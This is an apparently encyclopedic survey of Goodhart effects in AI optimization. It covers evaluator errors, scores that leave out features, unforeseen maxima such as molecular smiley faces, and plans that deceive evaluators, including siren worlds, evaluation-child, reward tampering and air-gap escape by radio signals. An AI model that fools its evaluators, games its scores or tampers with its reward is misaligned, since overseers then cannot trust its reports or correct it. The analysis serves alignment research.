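Gui and colleagues show that testing searches of up to n plans cannot rule out a fall in the chosen plan's true value at a larger n. A flaw that affects only the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n is around 1/δ. If the evaluator gives a heavy-tailed error to one plan in a million, a search over a thousand plans includes such a plan at most 0.1% of the time, but a large enough search still chooses plans that are, on average, no better than a random draw.

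### Why independent errors never do worse than chance

In all these cases, the plans that pass the filter are worth at least as much on average as a random plan. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as a plan's error is independent of its true value. A plan with error x passes the filter if its true value is at least t − x. Removing the plans below that cutoff can't lower the average value of the rest, so the survivors with error x are worth at least E[V] on average. Since this is true for every x, it is also true of all the survivors together.

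This makes it hard to build a simple model in which selection does harm. *Constructing Goodhart* tries to find a system in which optimizing a nearly correct measure gives worse results than not optimizing, and calls the task "surprisingly non-trivial".

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". In the comments on the post, a reader objected that such a planner only ends up where it started, and that an AI company might take the theorem as permission to proceed at full speed. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may itself be bad. Doing no better than random would be a disaster if a random plan from a very capable system would put the world in a random state.

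### When the worst plans have the noisiest scores

The guarantee fails when errors depend on true value, even if the evaluator is unbiased for every plan. Suppose that 99% of the candidates are ordinary plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that the evaluator scores them perfectly. The other 1% are bad plans worth −10 each. Their scores are also right on average, but the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10. Across all plans, the correlation between score and value is 0.82. These are the results of choosing the highest-scored of n plans:

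| Plans drawn (n) | A bad plan wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.39 |
| 30 | 3.4% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 60% | −4.76 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | −10.00 |

An ordinary plan has to be three standard deviations better than average to score above 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. A bad plan needs an error of more than +13, but that is only 1.3 standard deviations for a bad plan's error, so it happens 9.7% of the time. Bad plans make up 1% of all candidates, 42% of those that score above 3, and 96% of those that score above 4.

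In the raffle, nearly every prize was a widget, so picking at random was about as bad as picking the highest-scored prize. Here bad plans are rare, so a random pick usually avoids them, but a strong search almost always finds one.

Every error in this example is either zero or normally distributed, so light tails don't guarantee that more search helps. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal but their spread depends on true value, the true value of the selected plan approaches the level with the widest spread as the search grows. If that level is below average, a large enough search does worse than picking a plan at random. In one of their simulations where search backfired, the evaluator still ranked about 83% of pairs of plans correctly.

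*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the turn comes for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have a lower mean μw but a larger standard deviation σw. With the earlier approximation of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for the highest of n scores, the highest right and wrong scores are equal at

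n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

This is a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best n. It is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000.

If true value has no lower limit, the harm has no limit either. Thomas and Kwa ask readers to construct such a case for an unbiased evaluator. In one solution, the evaluator scores every good plan correctly but adds or subtracts v² − v, with equal probability, when a plan's true value v is negative. A plan worth −5 then gets an error of +30 or −30, so half the time it scores 25 and beats a plan worth 24. As the threshold rises, the typical plan that passes it gets worse.

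The errors in that solution are huge for terrible plans, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that making the evaluator equally precise everywhere would not be enough. In their construction, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value. Only the shape of its distribution changes, with heavier tails for worse plans, yet the average value of the selected plans still falls without limit.

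Making an evaluator more accurate can also stop the planner from finding excellent plans if the improvement is uneven. Suppose that true values are standard normal and all errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The regression formula applies, so the expected value of the chosen plan grows without limit as search increases. If the errors are then removed from every plan worth more than 1 or less than −1, a plan in the upper group must be worth 6 to score 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. A plan worth 1 can reach the same score with an error of only 2.5 standard deviations. A comment in the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post uses this example and tentatively puts the limit of the expected value at 0. The limit is actually 1, because among the plans that still have errors, those worth close to 1 are the most likely to get very high scores.

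### Errors that are biased as well as dependent

The evaluators in the previous examples are right on average for every plan. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that restriction and study several ways in which value and error can be linked. When both have light tails, they find that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect that results. The jointly normal case shows why. If value and error have covariance k, the regression formula becomes

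E[V | U = u] = u · (σV² + k) / (σV² + σX² + 2k).

Expected value still rises linearly with the score unless k is below −σV². In that case, score and value are negatively correlated, and the evaluator would perform badly even on ordinary plans. This result is compatible with the example of the bad plans worth −10. The damage there occurred because the spread of errors varied with true value, and a joint normal distribution has the same spread at every true value.

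Their example of the strong form of Goodhart's law combines a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed errors. True values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The error on a plan worth v is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount that averages 1/v, so a plan worth 3 has an average error of 1.33 and a plan worth 0.01 has an average error of 101. Among plans with errors above x, the average true value is exactly 1/x. Very high scores come almost entirely from errors, so as the planner selects for higher scores, the true value of its choice falls towards zero, the lowest value possible, while a random plan would be worth 1 on average.

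Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that with this kind of link, the goal falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. For independent errors, Gui and colleagues found instead that heavier tails bring a faster return to the average. Predicting how quickly selection will fail therefore requires knowing how errors relate to value, as well as how heavy their tail is.

### Whether real errors fit the model

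In a review of Thomas and Kwa's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy welcomed the mathematics but found it implausible that errors would behave like independent noise. People usually choose a measure because it works well in ordinary situations, but in other situations it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. Smiles on human-looking faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal, but may be helpless against one written with superhuman skill at manipulation.

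Thomas and Kwa largely agree. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and also to be harder to evaluate, which would link the spread of value to the spread of error. The link may sometimes help, since a mathematical proof that a computer can check is both valuable and easy to evaluate. They also warn that training an AI system differs from filtering random plans, and that U − V may not be a natural quantity to single out. In replies to comments, they wrote that the failures Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal are probably more important overall. They had assumed that error and value are independent to show that selection can go wrong even without those failures.

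They advised having a reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, that training will differ from filtering in a helpful way, or that dependence works in the planner's favour. One commenter replied that if independence is unrealistic, only the last two options remain. That seems right, because light-tailed errors are safe only under an independence assumption that nobody in the discussion defended as realistic, and the example of bad plans worth −10 shows how easily that safety is lost.

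To show how dependence can arise in a small example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The evaluator had the right model of the user but underestimated this drift. Over a wide range of candidate algorithms, the correlation between score and true value was 0.8. But when El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 candidates, the highest-scored one had a score of 61,099 and a true value of 986, while the best had a true value of 56,539. They describe the example as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

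Gui and colleagues looked for the same failure in reward models, networks trained to score language models' answers. They tested 13 of them on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as answers in general. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Independent errors can't explain this, so that model's errors must have depended on whether the program worked. The results for the other combinations are encouraging for searches of up to 32 answers, but they don't show what happens in larger searches.

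## What the evaluator leaves out

An evaluator can also be wrong in a predictable direction because it ignores something that matters. A school that judges teaching methods only by test results will choose the method with the best results, even if that method leaves pupils hating the subject. Measuring the results more precisely would not help, because the school still wouldn't be measuring how pupils feel about the subject.

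### Features that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. It describes a state of the world as a list of numerical features, each with a lowest possible value. True value V rises with every feature, and so do the resources a state requires. The planner can only reach states that stay within a fixed resource limit. The score U rises with every feature it counts, but it leaves out at least one.

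Their first theorem is that if the planner settles on a state with the highest possible score, every uncounted feature is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were above that value. Lowering it slightly wouldn't change the score, but would free resources that the planner could use to increase a counted feature slightly. This would raise the score, so the original state could not have had the highest possible score. The argument works no matter how much people value the uncounted feature.

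Their example is a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each number is 5. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, so true value is 16. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, moving resources towards them can at first raise true value to 20. But the score is highest when both are about 7.07 and the other two are zero, and true value is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

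The proof assumes that giving up some of an uncounted feature always frees resources for a counted one, which is often false. A delivery company might score its schedules only on speed and ignore drivers' rest, but exhausted drivers are slow, so even the fastest schedule includes some rest. The theorem applies only where the uncounted feature uses up resources without helping to produce a counted feature.

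### Happiness and beauty

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) reduces the model to two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is V = x + y, the score is U = x, and neither feature can be negative. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before.

The best state splits the resources equally, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and V is about 6.64. The highest-scored state has no beauty, so y is 0 and 2^y is 1. This leaves 19 for happiness, so x is log₂ 19, and both x and V are about 4.25.

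Maximizing x is an improvement when the starting point is (2, 2), because V rises from 4 to 4.25, but not when it is (3, 3), because V falls from 6 to 4.25.

The table follows a planner that starts at (3, 3), raises x step by step, and gives up y only when it has to.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
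| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, spare resources let x rise without lowering y. After that, y falls at a rate of 2^(x−y) units per unit of x. This rate is 1.5 when the spare resources run out, 4 at x = 4 and 19 at the end. At x = 4, the planner has reached 94% of the highest possible score and V is no lower than at the start, so the whole net loss in V comes from the last 6% of the score.

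The error in this example is X = U − V = −y, so the evaluator never overrates a state. It scores the chosen state correctly, so the disappointment is zero, but the regret is about 2.4. If the evaluator had treated beauty as fixed at 3, the score would have been x + 3, and the planner would have made the same choice with a disappointment of 3. The chosen state is still better than a state drawn uniformly from the feasible region, which is worth about 3.8 on average, but worse than one drawn from close to (3, 3).

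### How bad it can get

A state with every uncounted feature at its floor may or may not be terrible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states worth at least that much and within the cost limit form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the cost limit or lowers true value below the chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each further increase in a feature adds less value or costs more than the last.

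They prove that Compactness holds if and only if maximizing an incomplete score can reduce true value without limit when the floors are low enough. This condition means that for any incomplete score, any uncounted feature and any level of true value, the feature's floor can be set low enough that maximizing the score brings true value down to that level or below.

Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10, the highest possible x would only rise from 4.25 to 4.32, while V would drop to about −5.7. The planner would give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) expect such trades whenever a score omits something relevant to the goal. They argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful.

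Neth argues that Compactness is both too strong and too weak. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that the floors are low enough for any harm to occur. The example satisfies Compactness, yet a planner starting at (2, 2) makes things better because beauty can't fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower limit, and a condition for harm should not depend on whether there is such a limit. Suppose that V is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) instead of x + y. This ranks all the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The planner makes the same choice, which is still worse than (3, 3). But every state is now worth at least 0, however negative y is, so the set of states worth at least 0 is no longer bounded and Compactness fails.

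Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one uncounted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some uncounted feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance guarantees regret, because the planner ends in a state that cannot be the best one. Actual Balance guarantees that the planner ends in a worse state than it started in. The happiness example always meets Minimal Balance, since beauty is 3.32 in the best state. It meets Actual Balance when the planner starts at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not when it starts at (2, 2).

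Neither condition depends on the scale used for true value, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Replacing x + y with the limited version therefore affects neither condition.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. In a good settlement, the people with no representative at the table would not all end up with nothing. The case for Actual Balance is that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so pushing a valuable feature to its floor would probably make the world worse. This may be true of many features, but it has to be checked for each one. Once the first theorem shows that the feature will end at its floor, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion.

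It is still useful because it identifies what a designer needs to find out. In one of Neth's examples, a university department maximizes its number of publications. The department should ask whether any number of insignificant papers would be better than its current research. If not, it should not maximize publications without limit.

### When an incomplete score is harmless

A score can leave out something valuable and still lead to the best choice. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is V = x + 2y, the score is U = y, and x + y can be at most 5. If neither feature can be negative, the planner chooses (0, 5), which has a true value of 10. No other feasible state is worth more, because replacing a unit of x with a unit of y adds 1 to the true value.

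A high floor also limits the damage. If something outside the planner's control kept beauty at 3 or more in the original example, maximizing happiness would give V = 6.58, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the planner must leave every uncounted feature unchanged. Any increase in the score then increases true value, provided the score correctly measures the value of the counted features given the fixed levels of the others. This is difficult because the planner would have to protect features that nobody has listed.

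An incomplete score can also be a good guide to small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of resources. They prove that if the score includes the most sensitive features and the planner doesn't waste resources, sufficiently small improvements in the score also improve the world. In the happiness example, the scarcer feature is always more sensitive, so trading beauty for happiness helps as long as x is below y.

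People could therefore keep changing the score as sensitivities change. If the score includes both the most and the least sensitive features, and all the others are held fixed, this process converges to the best state under some further assumptions. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would have little need for an incomplete score.

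*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small changes. In its model, a highly capable agent that maximizes an underspecified goal causes a catastrophe, but even a goal that conveys very little information can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general limit on regret for any evaluator. With b as the truly best plan and c as the chosen one, it simplifies to

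V(b) − V(c) ≤ [V(b) − U(c)] + (largest value of X over all plans).

Regret is therefore small if the evaluator doesn't seriously overrate any plan and scores at least one nearly optimal plan about right. In the happiness example, the largest error is zero and the bracketed term is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This term equals the regret, so all the regret comes from underrating the balanced states.

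*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) applies a much stricter test. It counts a score as safe to optimize only if the score never ranks two policies in the opposite order from their true values. Very few scores pass, but an argmax planner doesn't need one that does. The ranking can contain any number of mistakes as long as the top plan is good.

### Features that count for too little

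Ignoring a feature completely is an extreme case. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding workers for easily measured tasks draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The agent in the paper acts as if it maximized a mixture of the score and the true value, so it puts too little effort, but not necessarily none, into features the score omits.

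The damage from leaving a feature out of the score depends on how far the score alone determines what the agent does. Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between two features that matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score counts only one. An agent that maximizes only the score spends nothing on the other feature and loses 29% of the achievable value. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and the true value spends 20% of its effort on the uncounted feature, instead of the ideal 50%, and loses only 5%.

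Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators omit more as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs matters and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the evaluator covers a shrinking fraction of the features. But this fraction counts every feature equally, so an evaluator could miss most features and still cover most of what matters.

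An evaluator that counts every feature people care about can still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs the features wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such evaluators, whose scores rise with every feature. These scores always lead to a state in which no feature can rise without another falling. But they prove that every such state, including the worst, can be reached with some score that counts every feature. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but serves as many cheap meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

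How much a wrong weight matters depends on the available trade-offs. In the happiness example, the score 20x + y leads to the same state as ignoring beauty altogether. But the score 2x + y, which gives happiness twice its proper weight, leads to x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, where V is only 0.17 below its maximum. The loss is small because each feature gets harder to increase as it grows. When the difficulty stays constant, a similar mistake can lose much more value. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is 2x + y and the score is x + 2y, the planner chooses a state worth 5 when the best available state is worth 10.

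### A maximum nobody foresaw

People who choose a score usually imagine a few plans that would do well on it and check that those plans are good. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this can fail. A programmer considers a set of plans, finds that plan π₁ has the highest expected score, and correctly judges it beneficial. But the planner searches a larger set that includes a plan π₀ the programmer never thought of. If π₀ scores higher than π₁ and is useless or harmful, the planner carries it out anyway.

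The best-known example is a machine that maximizes smiles. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by them.

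In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that examples of ordinary smiles don't determine how a machine will classify a tiny molecular smiley face, because many different rules fit the same examples. He added that even a perfect detector of human smiles would not solve the problem, because a powerful enough machine could wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The detector would make no mistakes, but the score would still not measure happiness.

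Smiles seem like a reasonable measure because making people happy really does produce more of them. Some invented numbers show why this is not enough:

| Outcome | True value | Smiles per day |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 50 | 10^11 |
| Much happier people | 100 | 2 × 10^11 |
| All available matter made into tiny smiling faces | 0 | 10^41 |

The best outcome has twice as many smiles as the present world, so the measure looks sound if you compare only the first two rows. But the third row, which has no value, has vastly more smiles than the best outcome. Maximizing happiness also produces smiles because happy people smile, but maximizing smiles can leave out happiness because a smile doesn't require a happy person. Neth's example has the same asymmetry. From (3, 3), maximizing true value raises the score from 3 to 3.32, but maximizing the score lowers true value.

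Today, the easiest way to make someone smile is usually to cheer them up. Neglecting happiness would therefore lower the score, just as neglecting rest would slow the delivery drivers down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument starts to apply when a planner can produce smiles without making people happy, because making them happy then uses up resources without raising the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than ordinary noise because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the range of typical options.

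Arbital's other example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing the data from its senses. Schmidhuber expected this to motivate science and art, since both reveal patterns in the world. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key is revealed, when they become almost perfectly compressible. Arbital suggests that people overlook such plans because people look for options they find attractive, and this one is strange and worthless.

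Testing may not reveal the problem either. Cross and colleagues consider a test that samples states and accepts an evaluator if its score is close to the true value in nearly all of them. In their model, states vary continuously and all values lie between 0 and 1. However strict the test is, some evaluator passes it and still gives its highest score to the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the true value function at its lowest point. They acknowledge that this evaluator is not particularly natural, and the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one like it.

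A designer who discovers that the highest-scored plan is bad can add a penalty for it, but Arbital warns that the plan with the next-highest score is often very similar. For example, a penalty for making molecular smiley faces might only lead the planner to make slightly larger ones.

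## Plans that deceive the evaluator

If a formula rewards molecular smiley faces, its designer could replace it with a careful human judge, who would immediately reject a plan to make them. But people make mistakes too, and a plan can score well by causing them. Suppose a plan begins with a long message to the judge that would convince almost anyone the plan is wonderful. The plan then gets a high score no matter what it does afterwards. This plan is adversarial, meaning that it scores highly because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator.

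In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that a planner that maximizes an evaluator's score over all possible plans will choose a plan that deceives the evaluator. They doubted that anyone could build an evaluator good enough to withstand such a search.

### The argument in steps

Their example is an AI whose job is to make as many diamonds as possible. One part of it, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

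- If the planner has enough actions to choose from and enough time, some possible plans would fool the evaluator.
- An exhaustive search considers every possible plan, including those.
- At least one of them scores higher than every honest plan, meaning every plan whose score reflects the diamonds it would really produce.
- The planner therefore carries out a plan that fools the evaluator.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open how bad the outcome would be. A plan that sends a persuasive message and then does nothing makes no diamonds, so the regret is large, but a random plan would probably make no diamonds either. For the outcome to be worse than a random plan's, the winning plan must also do damage. Turner and Baker give one reason to expect this. A plan could fool a person by building a powerful AI to do the persuading, and a fairly short plan might be enough to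 start such an AI.

Three different evaluators of plans to make diamonds might fail in different ways. The first is a group of people with enhanced minds who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce in the next century. Some long sequence of actions might impair the thinking of anyone who studied it, causing them to stop early and write down a huge number. The second evaluator predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds with a simple formula. A plan could exploit a mistake in the prediction or the formula, or produce diamonds that exist only at that moment. The third relies on a learned concept of a diamond, so the winning plan makes whatever objects activate that concept most strongly. An argmax planner, which picks the highest-scored plan, would exploit all three evaluators, although only the people in the first example are deceived in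 the ordinary sense.

### Whether such plans exist

There are about 3 × 10^141 possible messages of 100 letters, and an exhaustive search over plans that send such a message would include them all. If any of them would make the judge write down a huge number, the search would find it.

But a large number of plans doesn't guarantee that any of them fools the evaluator. There are about 2 × 10^77 ways to fill a sudoku grid with digits, and a simple program can judge every one of them correctly because everything it has to check is in the grid. An argmax planner with that evaluator would solve puzzles that its designers could not. A plan to make diamonds is harder to judge because its value depends on its effects on the world, which the evaluator has to predict.

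Turner accepts that the danger is small when the planner chooses from a few simple actions. This matters for the proposed approval-directed agent, which picks each action by how highly an overseer would rate it and so never searches over whole plans. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects some of the possible texts to fool the overseer.

An evaluator can be deceived even when the goal is simple. Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 possible games, so a program can check them all. But if the planner can do anything in the real world, including talking to the judge, it might get a high score by falsely convincing the judge that it won. Turner and Baker argue that the evaluator would fail for this game, and also for planting flowers and petting dogs. They infer that the difficulty comes from the search rather than from the complexity of human values.

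One reader objected that the argument is too broad. Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. The argmax planner then does that, and no other plan can fool the evaluator. Turner agreed, and narrowed the claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. Nobody knows how to build an argmax planner that acts in the real world, finds such a plan and does what its designers wanted. If the designers have written down the plan they want, they don't need a planner to search for it.

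Another commenter proposed an evaluator that avoids both problems. It would simulate a wise future civilization that works out the best program for an AI to run. It would then compare each plan letter by letter with "run this program and shut down" and give a score of 1 only to an exact match. Nobody today could specify the program, but no other plan could fool the evaluator, because it would only check whether the text matched. Turner called this a good point but doubted that a text comparison would be enough. If the evaluator had to interpret the plan to make sure that it ran the intended program, a misleading plan could fool it again.

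### Whether a deceptive plan would score highest

An honest plan can produce only as many diamonds as the planner's resources allow, so its score is limited if the evaluator is accurate. A mistaken score might be any number. If scores have no upper limit, a plan that causes one serious evaluation error can therefore outscore every honest plan.

Limiting the scores may not stop the planner from choosing a deceptive plan. Rescaling all the scores to between 0 and 1 without reordering the plans doesn't change which one the planner chooses. A hard cap, which turns every score above 1 into 1, can create ties between honest and deceptive plans. If the planner breaks ties at random and 10 honest plans share the top score with 990 deceptive ones, it picks an honest plan 1% of the time. Turner and Baker concede that some good plans might reach the cap, but they suspect many bad ones would too.

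If the score is the probability that a plan succeeds, an accurate evaluator gives an honest plan less than the maximum score of 1 if the plan could fail. A deceptive plan can then outscore the best honest plan by looking slightly more likely to succeed.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described a similar problem in 2014. He imagined a superintelligent AI that secretly wants to do harm but can only design possible futures and show them to people, along with the steps to reach each one. If people approve of a future, it happens. The AI would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering at a level of detail that no inspector will reach. The longer the inspectors look, the more they seem to learn about their own values, and every doubt they have leads to a reassuring discovery.

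Armstrong then removed the malicious AI from the scenario. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it, so an exhaustive search for the future that best satisfies the inspectors will find it.

Good worlds might still outnumber siren worlds among the top scorers, since hiding suffering takes extra resources. Armstrong worried more about "marketing worlds", where all resources go toward impressing the inspector, even if there is nothing evil to hide. He compared a world of independent, happy people with a world of lifelike puppets that a superintelligence controls completely. The puppets can display anything the happy people would, and they can also perform for the inspector, whom the happy people would ignore. The puppet world should therefore score at least as high, as long as controlling the puppets takes no more resources than making people happy.

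Adding checks doesn't remove the problem. If one program summarizes each world, another examines it, and a person then looks at the result, the search selects for worlds that pass all three checks. Each check still rules out some bad worlds, so adding checks can help if no remaining bad world outscores the good ones.

### Whether the planner would consider it

No real planner considers every possible plan, so the second premise is true only of idealized planners. Armstrong thought limiting the search could avoid siren worlds. For example, 25 important yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible futures, which is too few to make a marketing world likely. He added that none of the decisions may involve switching on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

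A small search also has to include a good plan. Armstrong guessed that a thousand random futures would contain neither a siren world nor a good one, and that finding a good one might take at least a trillion. Limiting the search therefore works only if good plans are much more common than deceptive ones, or if the planner has a way of generating good ones. Satisficing and quantilizing, which don't require choosing the top-scored plan, face a similar problem.

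Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a planner isn't safe just because it considers only two or three plans. Those plans are not random, so their safety depends on how the planner came up with them. If it generated them by working out what the evaluator would score highly, most of the search happened before the evaluator scored any plan.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker illustrate this with a thought experiment about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. Suppose she can change what he cares about. In one version, he comes to care only about doing things she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, he comes to care about working hard and behaving well. They call the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

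Both boys improve at first. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and she usually rates hard work highly. But she is attracted to his gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. As evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he studies a little less and spends more time near the gym.

Then both boys become far more intelligent. Evaluation-child works out how his mother judges plans and looks for weaknesses. Perhaps writing some strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million, when good plans usually get 8 or 9. He has no reason to prefer schoolwork to the symbols, because he never cared about schoolwork for its own sake. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because that isn't working hard.

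Turner later described how value-child might think. On the way into school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in his mathematics lesson, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He uses predictions to choose what to do, but he isn't trying to find the plan he would rate most highly.

Value-child can still make serious mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading a popular book on the brain and then asking a friend to operate on him to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child would have made the error by accident, whereas evaluation-child searches for errors.

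Shah objected that the story assumes value-child's mother succeeded in giving him the right values. She might instead have produced "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. It seems unfair to assume that she teaches perfectly when the story makes evaluation-child's mother a flawed evaluator.

### Choosing errors and looking for them

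The claim that argmax over a fixed score selects errors is easily confused with the claim that an agent that wants high evaluations will try to find errors. Selection alone can produce a bad choice, as when the delivery software in the earlier example chose the tunnel without representing the possibility that its own scores could be wrong. But it can produce a deceptive choice only if the search happens to come across a deceptive plan.

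An agent that wants high evaluations can study the judge and work out what message would be persuasive, instead of trying 3 × 10^141 messages one after another. Such an agent could consider only a handful of plans and still choose a deceptive one, so the second premise is unnecessary. The argument about motivation therefore applies to practical planners, unlike the argument about exhaustive search.

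Shah points out that an agent that maximizes evaluations of its diamond production has no preference between an accurate high score and an inaccurate one. It has a reason to fool the evaluator only if that is an easier or more effective way to raise the score.

It is also hard to say which agents want high evaluations. Turner says that a person who thinks of five plans for a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not maximizing evaluations. That description would fit only somebody whose sole aim was to find the plan they would rate as most fun. In another example, Bill finds that thieves have taken his diamonds and thinks hard about how to get them back, because he cares about diamonds. In a different version, Bill only wants to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to deceive himself.

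The difference is harder to see in a program. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It generates five changes to its current plan, predicts their consequences, and adopts a change if the predicted result is more diamonds. Shah replied that this looked like an agent maximizing the output of an evaluator. Turner admitted being somewhat unsure how to define the distinction, but argued that the source of the proposed changes matters. An agent rewarded in training for producing diamonds will tend to think of better ways to produce them, while an agent rewarded for high evaluations will also think of studying the evaluator. Shah agreed that the two agents would propose different plans, but said that anyone claiming that one is safer must then explain what training would reward.

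Neither claim is about tampering with the evaluator's hardware. An agent tampers if, for example, it alters the device that calculates its reward so that the device displays a higher number. One solution is for the agent to judge possible futures with its current evaluator, including futures in which it has altered the device. The higher number doesn't raise the current evaluator's score, so tampering gains the agent nothing. But this solution doesn't help evaluation-child, who already judges every plan by his current model of his mother. The problem can arise even if the evaluator doesn't exist. An agent that chooses plans by how highly Albert Einstein would have rated them can't tamper with Einstein, but it could still look for a plan that would have fooled him.

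### Two parts working against each other

Yudkowsky objected more generally to designs of this kind. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with the people operating it. The designers' choices determine everything that happens inside the AI, so they should not make it search for ways to hurt them and then rely on the search failing.

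Even if the search finds nothing, it wastes computing power, and the designers can't be sure that they have blocked every possibility. For example, disconnecting a computer from the internet might not stop an AI that can send radio signals by controlling how the computer uses its memory. Arbital still recommends disconnecting the computer, much as a nuclear power station has a containment building even though its designers don't intend the core to melt.

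Turner and Baker apply this to the actor and the grader. The actor tries to find plans that the grader overrates, and the grader has to work to avoid overrating them. A commenter argued that an AI using argmax would outcompete one that does not. Turner replied that the opposite was more likely, because argmax wastes effort on plans that are dangerous even to consider. A planner that thinks about how it searches could avoid those plans.

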